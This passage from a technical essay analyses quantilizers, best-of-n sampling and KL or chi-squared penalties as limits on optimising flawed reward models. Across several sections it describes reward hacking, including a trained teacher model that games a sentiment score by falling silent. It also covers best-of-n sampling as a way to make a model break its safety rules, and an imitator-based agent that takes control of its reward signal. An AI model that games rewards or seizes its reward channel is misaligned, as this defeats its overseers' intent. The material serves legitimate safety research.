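If each action is a whole response, the agent makes one choice instead of 200, so there are no per-token limits to multiply together. A program can't list 10⁹⁴ possible replies to find the top fraction q, but it can draw some replies from the model, score them, and choose among the best.

### Picking at random from the best samples

The procedure has three steps:

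1. Draw n responses independently from the base model.
2. Score each response and keep the k with the highest scores.
3. Return one of those k at random, each with probability 1/k.

This approximates a quantilizer with q = k/n, and it has the same cap on the likelihood ratio. To see why, take any response a. The first draw is a with probability P(a). Whatever the other draws are, the program returns the first draw with probability 1/k if it is among the best k, and never returns it otherwise. The chance that the first draw is a and the program returns it is therefore at most P(a)/k. The same is true of each of the n draws, so:

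Q(a) ≤ (n/k) · P(a)

With n = 100 and k = 10, no response becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the base model, and the expected hidden cost is at most 10 times the base model's. The proof doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or on the accuracy of the scores. A small sample may put the cutoff in the wrong place, but this lowers only the score and leaves both bounds intact. An exact 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 sampling also make no response more than 10 times as likely. If no two responses tie, the average response ranks at the 95th percentile of the base model's scores for the exact quantilizer, 94.6 for picking from the best 10 of 100, and 90.9 for taking the best of 10.

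An engineer can also draw a large sample of responses to a prompt, use it to estimate the cutoff score for the top fraction q, and then draw new responses until one passes. This second stage takes 1/q draws on average, regardless of how many responses are possible. If the engineer estimates the cutoff for the top 1% from 10,000 draws, the true fraction above it is usually between about 0.9% and 1.1%, so the cap is usually between about 90 and 110.

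The proof also covers programs that decide whether to continue after seeing the first scores. Such a program makes no response more than N̄ times as likely, where N̄ is the average number of draws. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) proposes one that draws a batch of responses, then draws a second only if the best response so far has a low percentile and the server is fast enough to make another batch worthwhile. The program converts scores to percentiles, which a quantilizer also uses, because a reward model's raw scores aren't comparable across prompts.

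Exponential weighting, the rule piKL uses in Diplomacy, can also work by sampling. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) describes an exact method that draws a response, accepts it with probability e^(v/β)/M, and otherwise tries again. Here v is the response's score, a smaller β favors high scores more strongly, and M is an upper bound on e^(v/β). For scores between 0 and 1, this takes up to M draws on average, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1, regardless of the number of possible responses. The paper's practical version draws a fixed number of responses and chooses among them as Yan and colleagues' agent does, so its cap is the number of draws.

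### When good responses are rare

Suppose one response in a million solves some task. On average, a program then needs a million draws to find the first solution. The chance of finding at least one is 63% with a million draws, 95% with three million, and about one in 16,000 with 64. If each response has 500 tokens, a million draws come to 500 million tokens.

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of responses sampled. If the base model writes a seriously harmful response once in ten billion tries, choosing the best of a million responses could produce one as often as once in 10,000 selections.

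A more efficient search would save computation but couldn't avoid the weaker guarantee. Any policy that solves the task half the time raises the total probability of the solutions from 0.000001 to 0.5, so at least one solution has a likelihood ratio of 500,000 or more. The only way to keep the cap low is to start with a base model that solves the task more often. If a stronger model solves it once in a hundred tries, a hundred draws are enough on average and the cap is 100. However, that cap is relative to the stronger model, which may be less safe.

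The score also has to pick out the solution. If the scoring program mistakenly gives a top score to one response in 100,000, a million draws will contain about ten such mistakes for every real solution.

The same arithmetic helps attackers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n is an effective way to make a model break its safety rules. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in a thousand tries, an attacker who can recognize compliance needs only about a thousand tries to get it.

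### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

Best-of-n is the procedure above with k = 1, so its likelihood ratio is at most n, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The two rules distribute the probability differently below that cap. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability of a response y under best-of-n:

Q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second removes the cases where they all score lower. The formula assumes that no two different responses have the same score.

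The next table applies it to the four actions from the first worked example, which had scores of 1, 3, 5 and 10.

| Action | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Best-of-5 | Ratio under best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.366 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.330 | 3.3 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.226 | 4.5 |
| **Mean score** | 2.35 | 5.75 | 5.09 | |
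| **KL divergence** | 0 | 1.21 | 0.72 | |

Best-of-5 sometimes returns A, because all five draws can be A. Its mean score is lower than the quantilizer's, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies for any other rule with a cap of 5. If D does 60 units of hidden harm, the expected harm is 13.6 under best-of-5 and 15 under the quantilizer.

For larger n, the rules differ more in KL divergence than in anything else. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most:

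log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can overstate the KL divergence, though earlier papers treated it as exact. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses. However large n is, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate for long texts, where the model almost never draws the same response twice. The table gives the figures for n = 64, with KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

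| | Best-of-64 | Quantilizer, q = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the likelihood ratio | 64 | 64 |
| KL divergence | at most 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Chance of outscoring one ordinary response | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Chance of returning a response outside the top 1/64 | 36% | 0% |

Best-of-64 has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer because it makes only the very best responses nearly 64 times as likely. A response at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, and one at the 95th becomes 2.5 times as likely. The quantilizer makes every response in its top 1/64 exactly 64 times as likely. In the worst case both rules multiply the hidden harm by 64, so the lower KL divergence does not make best-of-64 more cautious in that case. Best-of-n needs 293 draws to return a response from the top 1/64 at least 99% of the time, which raises the cap on that multiplier to 293.

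### How the true reward changes as n grows

A cap on hidden harm limits the worst case, but experiments can measure what usually happens when a program selects for a flawed score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the large model preferred. They then picked the response that a smaller model scored highest out of n and checked its true reward.

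The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed the formula:

R = d · (α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under the formula, the gain over the base model falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. For example, if the true reward peaked at n = 50, it would fall back to the base model's level at about n = 340,000. Larger proxies did better, as did proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy was hardly better than chance.

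Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting responses with high proxy scores would raise the true reward more slowly than the proxy score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy fails in another way, such as by being systematically wrong about the responses it scores highest.

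The measured loss also grew much more slowly than the cost theorem allows. In the formula, the loss term βd² grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while the theorem's cap on hidden cost grows in proportion to n. This is encouraging about ordinary quality, but an average over ordinary prompts can't be used to estimate how often selection would pick a rare and catastrophic response.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, whether it starts by rising or falling. They also scored 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top few percent, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With only the top 5% reversed, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n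 once n reached about 50.

In that setting, a quantilizer's random choice also helps little if q is too small. Best-of-5 returns a response from the misranked 5% about 23% of the time, compared with 25% for a quantilizer with q = 0.2. Best-of-64 returns one 96% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 1/64 always does. A quantilizer usually avoids these responses only if q is much larger than the misranked fraction.

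Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best n, or the best setting for a softer rule, from a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards. They tested it with small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the true reward rose and then fell, stopping at the peak avoided the loss. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best policy was the base model with no selection. The method works if a slow expert or a larger model can measure the true reward on a sample. It can't protect against a harm that nobody has thought to measure, the case Taylor's theorem covers.

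HedgeTune can also tune Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and returns the best. If it draws μ + 1 responses on average, the stopping argument above gives a cap of μ + 1. For a given average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible.

### Limits that more samples don't loosen

In best-of-n, the number of samples determines both how well the program searches and how far it departs from the base model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, identify this double role as the reason more computation can make the results worse. Suppose the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the base model's responses. A squared error is never negative, so it can take the place of the hidden cost in Taylor's bound, and under best-of-n it averages at most n · ε². The average size of the error is then at most:

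√n · ε

If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1 at n = 4, 0.5 at n = 100, and 1 at n = 400, where it no longer rules anything out. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss grows in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for this distribution:

Q(y) = P(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Here r(y) is the proxy score, β is a constant the engineer chooses, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that score below λ have zero probability, as they would under a quantilizer. Above λ, the likelihood ratio rises linearly with the score, while a quantilizer's ratio jumps to 1/q and stays there. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most about 1/β, however many samples the program draws. The program estimates λ from one set of samples, then draws more until it accepts a response.

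A sampled quantilizer has the same advantage if k grows along with n. The cap is 10 whether it chooses among the best 10 of 100 responses or the best 1,000 of 10,000, and the larger sample only makes the cutoff more accurate. With q fixed, the average error is at most ε/√q.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and n = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

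| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The limit prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

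*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that a well-chosen n is often enough. It measures success by how often a response beats one from the base model, and the reward model's accuracy by how often it ranks a pair of ordinary responses correctly. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so Sriraman and Block add a penalty on the total amount by which the new policy's probabilities exceed M times the base probabilities. They proved that the resulting method doesn't get worse as n grows. By the same measures, the method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than this one. A quantilizer with q = 1/M would incur no penalty, because it never exceeds M times any base probability.

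Other work from 2026 tries to correct the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the estimated reward of responses that look unlike familiar ones. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several reward models, calibrating the weights to reduce reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should depart from the base model, given the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. Better scores reduce the harm from selection, but only a limit on the likelihood ratio also covers unanticipated errors.

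### Training the selection into the model

Drawing 64 responses for every request is expensive, so developers often train a model to write the kind of response that selection would have chosen. Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark*, did this in 2022 with a design close to a quantilizer:

1. The model writes responses to many prompts, and a reward function scores them.
2. The program sorts all the responses by score into equal groups, usually five.
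3. The model trains on every response, with a special token in front of the prompt that identifies the response's group.
4. The model writes new responses with the token for the top group, the program adds them to the collection, and the process repeats.

Users always get responses written with the top token. If the first round had a single prompt and the model learned perfectly, its output would match that of a quantilizer with q = 0.2, which makes no response more than 5 times as likely. With many prompts, this cap no longer applies to each one, because the program sorts all the responses together. If only one response in a thousand to a hostile prompt is polite enough for the top group, such responses become a thousand times as likely. Carey's filter has the same problem with games that start badly.

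The caps also multiply across rounds, as they did when Shi and colleagues retrained CALM. Lu and colleagues penalize departures from the original model, but their penalty averages the log ratios over the tokens that the original model would write. If a token's probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred, this penalty is only about 0.01, compared with 0.13 for the usual KL divergence.

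The method worked well for its purpose of making GPT-2 less toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, and the text stayed more natural than PPO's. The toxicity detector that produced these figures also supplied the reward, so the figures could partly reflect reward hacking. But human raters also favored Quark, judging its text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

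Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, come closer to a quantilizer in theory. Their method, QRPO, replaces each response's reward with u, its percentile among the base model's responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then aims for this policy:

Q(y) = P(y) · e^(u/β) / Z, where Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

Computing Z is normally infeasible because it is a sum over all possible responses. Percentiles avoid this problem because they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any model and reward, as long as ties are rare. The best response has u = 1, so the likelihood ratio is capped at e^(1/β)/Z, which is almost exactly 1/β for small β. At β = 0.1 the cap is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the average percentile is 0.9 instead of 0.95. Even a response with an extremely high reward can't exceed this cap, because its percentile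 can't be above 1.

QRPO can also train toward other targets by applying a function to the percentile u. If the function is log u, the target is exactly best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. If it jumps from zero to a very large value at u = 1 − q, the target is a quantilizer.

A trained network only approximates its target, and Matrenok and colleagues estimated the percentiles roughly, using one or three base responses per prompt for their best chat models. With one response, every estimated percentile is either 0 or 1. Many of their best models also used β = 0.003, which allows a ratio of 333 even in theory. QRPO still performed well. It raised the share of programming tests passed by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of responses, raised it to 30.2%. In chat, QRPO did better than the alternatives with Llama and about as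 well with Mistral.

A sampling program caps how likely each response can become, whatever the scores are. Training a model instead avoids drawing many responses for each request, but there is no longer a proof that the cap holds. An engineer would have to check that no response became too likely, and there are too many responses to check.

### Whether the selection is worth its cost

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that quantilizing makes a model more dangerous as well as more powerful, and also objects to the amount of computation it requires. Keeping the top fraction q takes about 1/q times as much computation as a single response and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection. At q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits for about 1,024 times the computation. The post expects the money to be better spent on training larger models for longer.

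The tradeoff between score and hidden cost depends on the task. If scores follow a bell curve, quantilizing at q = 0.1 raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations. Going to q = 0.01 adds only 0.91 more, and going to q = 0.001 adds another 0.70, while the cap on hidden cost grows tenfold each time. Mild selection therefore raises the score much more, relative to the cap, than strong selection does. The tradeoff is best when the base model sometimes succeeds and a program can check the answer. If the model solves a problem one time in 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 solves it every time, and its expected hidden cost is at most 20 times the base model's.

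A commenter on the post argues that quantilizers were only ever supposed to be safer than agents that don't start from a generative model, not to make such a model safer. This advantage applies when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter adds that a developer could avoid the compute needed for sampling by training a second model on the filtered responses, much as Quark does.

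Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper bound, and the post's author agreed that useful bounds are unlikely. Taylor's proof requires a small average harm under the base distribution, not a maximum for each action, so the objection isn't quite right about the theorem. But it matters in practice. If one response in a trillion did a quadrillion units of harm, the average would be 1,000 units per response, and no realistic amount of testing would reveal it.

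A third commenter suggested repeatedly training a model on its best outputs, so that its typical output slowly improves. A developer could then ask for the work of a fairly good biologist and get better research each time. The author replied that a gradual path could still lead from a typical human to a very dangerous model. The mathematics supports this worry, because ten rounds at q = 0.5 can make an output up to 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start, the same limit as one round at q = 1/1,024.

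An engineer can build a quantilizer today from a language model that seems safe, a reward model, and a program that draws responses until one scores above the chosen percentile. Best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. The theory gives a reason to prefer the quantilizer only when people can identify a safe policy but know nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative. If they know more, another rule may be better.

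A different criticism is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer limited to a few bits of output. According to this argument, a quantilizer at q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well as an agent that picks the best strategy it can describe in n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits.

An optimizer that can output slightly more than n bits can do at least as well as the cutoff of a quantilizer that samples from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution. Suppose a pseudorandom program draws a fixed list of strategies from that distribution. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy appears at around position 2ⁿ. Writing down that position takes about n bits, and the optimizer needs only slightly more to output "carry out strategy number m". In best-of-64 sampling, for example, naming the best sample takes 6 bits.

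In the other direction, there are at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies with descriptions of n bits or fewer. Suppose the base distribution gives each of them a probability of at least q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, for some small constant c. The best of them is then probable enough to fill the top fraction q by itself, so a quantilizer with that q picks either this strategy or one that scores at least as well. The argument's conclusion is that quantilizers are no improvement on limiting an AI's output, an approach that MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

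The equivalence holds for scores but not for hidden harms. Its second half also assumes that strategies with short descriptions are fairly likely under the base distribution, which isn't true of careful human behavior. Suppose an agent controls a computer through a menu of 1,024 commands, one of which erases a hospital's records. Naming any command takes 10 bits, so an optimizer limited to 10 bits will choose the erase command every time if it has the highest proxy score. If a careful person would choose it one time in a trillion, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 chooses it at most about one time in a billion.

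## Limiting how far whole outputs depart from the base model

Best-of-n limits the likelihood ratio through the number of draws, so the program never has to calculate the ratio. With a language model, the program could calculate it by adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) computes this kind of sum in a single pass through the model, without generating anything. If two models assign a response log-probabilities of −700 and −710, the likelihood ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The program evaluates only the response it is checking, so the number of other possible responses doesn't affect the calculation.

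Developers mostly use these ratios during training, by penalizing the average log ratio. Other methods cap the ratio for each finished text, as a quantilizer does.

### A penalty on the average departure

When developers train a chat model by reinforcement learning, they usually look for the policy Q that maximizes:

E_Q[r(y)] − β · KL(Q‖P)

Here r(y) is the proxy score of response y, P is the base model, and β sets the price of departing from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each response to zero:

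r(y) − β · (log(Q(y)/P(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for Q gives the exponential weighting that piKL uses in Diplomacy, with Q(y) proportional to P(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats RL with a KL penalty as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

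If scores lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution never makes a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base model, however long the response is. But training only approximates this solution, and the penalty itself limits only an average across responses.

If the base model writes a harmful response once in 100 million tries, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model could write it 58% of the time, while one with a max-divergence of 10 nats could write it only about once in 4,500 tries. Producing a rare response y a fraction α of the time requires a KL divergence of roughly α · log(α/P(y)), where P(y) is the base model's probability of writing y, so the required divergence grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity. If α is 1%, making the response a million times rarer under the base model adds only 0.14 nats.

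### Rewards with extreme errors

This weakness matters most when the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model at the same time.

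Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Each policy in the table below raises the probability of rewards above t enough that those rewards contribute at least 10 points to the average.

| Threshold t | Chance under the base model | Chance under the new policy | Likelihood ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁵ | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 0.02 |
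| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10¹³ | 0.0003 |

Going down the table, the KL divergence decreases while the likelihood ratio increases. If the extreme rewards are scoring errors, the last policy is no better than the base model, because it behaves like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and exploits the reward model the rest of the time.

A quantilizer at q = 0.1 couldn't follow any of these policies, because its likelihood ratio never exceeds 10. Heavy-tailed errors can still affect it, though. Kwa and colleagues also studied selecting responses that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, the average true quality falls back to the base model's level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore mostly select responses that score highly because of error. Its cap would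 still limit the harm, but it would take on that risk for almost no gain.

With light-tailed errors, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, responses keep improving as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The highest-scoring one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under a Llama chat model was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

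This failure doesn't seem to threaten those reward models. But Gao and colleagues still saw the true reward fall under strong selection, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because errors and quality aren't independent in practice. Future rewards could also have heavier tails, as financial returns do. Clipping the profits used to train a stock-trading agent would limit the extremes, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to avoid enormous losses.

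### Penalizing the ratio, and counting states

A penalty can respond more strongly to rare outputs if it averages the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm. This is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(Q‖P) = E_Q[Q(y)/P(y)] − 1

The earlier policy, which chose a one-in-a-hundred-million action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 0.13 from the base model but a χ² divergence of about 10,000.

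Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee in terms of χ² divergence. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero under the base policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

The formula also applies to quantilizers, whose χ² divergence is at most 1/q − 1. At q = 0.1 that is 9, and if proxy scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is 1.75 standard deviations. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, the true reward must then rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. The formula guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.81, or above 0.96 at q = 0.01. Unlike Taylor's bound, this one requires an estimate of the correlation, but it can guarantee that selection improves the true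 reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the limit to the states and actions an agent encounters over time, much as Kosoy did for small mazes. Their simulated insulin pump shows why this matters. The proxy includes the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less than the base policy would at each step, and over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in that task and in training a chatbot, using the best penalty strength found for each method.

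| Training | Insulin pump (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −47.6 | – |

For the insulin pump, nearly all the improvement came from measuring divergence over states instead of actions, and replacing KL with χ² added little. For the chatbot, the difference between KL and χ² is within the variation between runs. The chatbot has no separate results for states because measuring over states is equivalent to measuring over actions for a single reply. The two measures differ when a language model works over many turns or uses tools.

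The limit on states depends on state frequencies that nobody can calculate exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate the ratios. The estimate may be poor where the base policy supplies few examples. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

### Imitators that can't rule things out

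All these limits are relative to the base model, which at best approximates the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that a policy can stay close to the base model without staying close to those people. As with top-p sampling, if the base model gives any probability to something that people never do, the likelihood ratio and the KL divergence relative to people are both infinite, even for a policy that copies the base model exactly. Ordinary training doesn't force that probability to zero.

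Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen. The imitator gives each explanation a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so it favors simple explanations, and then updates those weights on the data. Now suppose something happens for the first time. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's behavior well.
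2. Modify it so that it makes the same predictions until the new event occurs and pursues the reward from then on.
3. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. This covers the code for recognizing the event, computing the reward and searching for a good policy.
4. Both programs predicted everything so far equally well, so the data can't have lowered the weight of the modified one relative to the original.
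5. The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking programs at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its belief.

A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward can then have a KL divergence of only about Δ bits from the imitator, even if no person would behave that way. This is a problem if the only ways to earn so much reward are harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal. The number Δ doesn't depend on how long the agent continues afterward. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. The agent can also imitate people while it waits for such an event, without using any of its KL budget.

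The proof limits the likelihood ratio for every sequence of actions, as well as the average. The imitator gives the reward-seeking programs a 2^(−Δ) share, so no sequence has a ratio above 2^Δ under the reward-seeking policy. A cap on the ratio therefore excludes that policy only if the cap is lower than 2^Δ, as it would be for a mild quantilizer. If Δ were 30 and the imitator gave the harmful policy a share of exactly 2^(−30), a quantilizer over whole sequences at q = 0.1 would follow that policy at most about once in 100 million tries. In the same case, an agent with a KL budget of 20 nats could follow it about 97% of the time.

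Real language models are not ideal imitators of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an experiment. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token episode. The original Mixtral served as the base model.

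An ordinary per-token penalty proved hard to tune. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward could outweigh the penalty, and with a larger penalty the teacher learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. After each token, the program subtracts that token's log ratio from the remaining budget, and the network sets how much of what is left to use on the next token. They compared budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

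With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty exchanges fit into one episode. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy but couldn't always maintain it.

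GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and picked the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens without raising the total KL limit. The average KL per token fell, but the share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A low KL divergence per token is therefore no evidence that a long text resembles the base model's writing.

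A budget of 10 nats allows the trained model to always produce a behavior that the base model produces once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. But Mixtral learned from web pages, which probably include some broken transcripts with empty lines, so it may have imitated its data correctly. Either way, training led to a simple pattern that was unlikely but possible under the base model, and the trained model repeated it for the rest of the episode.

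Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how a person acts and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the person for help. If the set includes the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A quantilizer's cap or a KL limit set relative to the imitator is then at least as strict relative to the person. Requests for help also become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a handful of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

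### Near access-freeness

Taking the lowest probability is practical with just two models if the aim is narrower. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) aims to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. For each work C, its standard of safety is a model trained without C. Any resemblance between that model's output and C is a coincidence, which copyright law allows.

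A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

The model safe_C is trained without the work C. If copying C is treated as the hidden cost and 1/q = 2ᵏ, Taylor's bound implies that p copies C at most 2ᵏ times as often as safe_C does. Vyas and colleagues also allow a version based on KL divergence, but its guarantee holds only if the log ratio of p to safe_C stays close to its average.

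Training a separate model for every work would be far too expensive, but two models are enough if each work appears only once in the data. A developer splits the data in half and trains one model, q₁ or q₂, on each half, so at least one of them was not trained on any given work. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose each model outputs its own memorized poem half the time and the two models otherwise have the same output probabilities. Each poem has zero probability under the other model, so the combined model never outputs either poem. The remaining probability is 0.5, so rescaling doubles it and the cap is 2, meaning that no output is more than twice as likely as it was under either model.

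For long outputs, the rescaling would require a sum over every possible text. Vyas and colleagues avoid it with rejection sampling:

1. Draw an output y from any model p, such as one trained on all the data.
2. Calculate log₂(p(y)/q(y)) for each of the two safe models.
3. Return y if neither value exceeds k. Otherwise, start again.

If the program accepts a fraction ν of its draws, no output becomes more than 2ᵏ/ν times as likely as it is under either safe model. A smoother version accepts y with probability 2ᵏ · q(y)/p(y) when that is below 1.

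In a test with small images, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to the training data. A threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The bound allows an image to be up to 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as it would be under a safe model. They estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the probability of an exact copy is still negligible.

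The same reasoning helps with long texts. Vyas and colleagues combined two language models of 350 million parameters one token at a time. The limit averaged 0.228 bits per token, while the models' average uncertainty was about 3.2 bits per token. For a passage of 100 typical tokens, the cap grows to a factor of about 2²³, or 7 million, but the chance that a safe model writes that exact passage is only about 2⁻³²². The bound on copying gets tighter with length because the chance of coincidental copying falls faster than the cap grows. Most harms don't become so much less likely with length. A safe model's chance of giving bad medical advice, for example, doesn't shrink by a factor of nine with each extra token, so a cap of 7 million would be useless against it.

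Checking whole texts against a fixed threshold avoids the growing cap but rejects a larger share of texts as they get longer. If p and a safe model differ by an average of 0.1 bits per token, the log ratio averages 100 bits over 1,000 tokens, and a threshold of 10 bits rejects almost every text. Raising the threshold in proportion to length would keep the acceptance rate up, but the cap would again grow exponentially.

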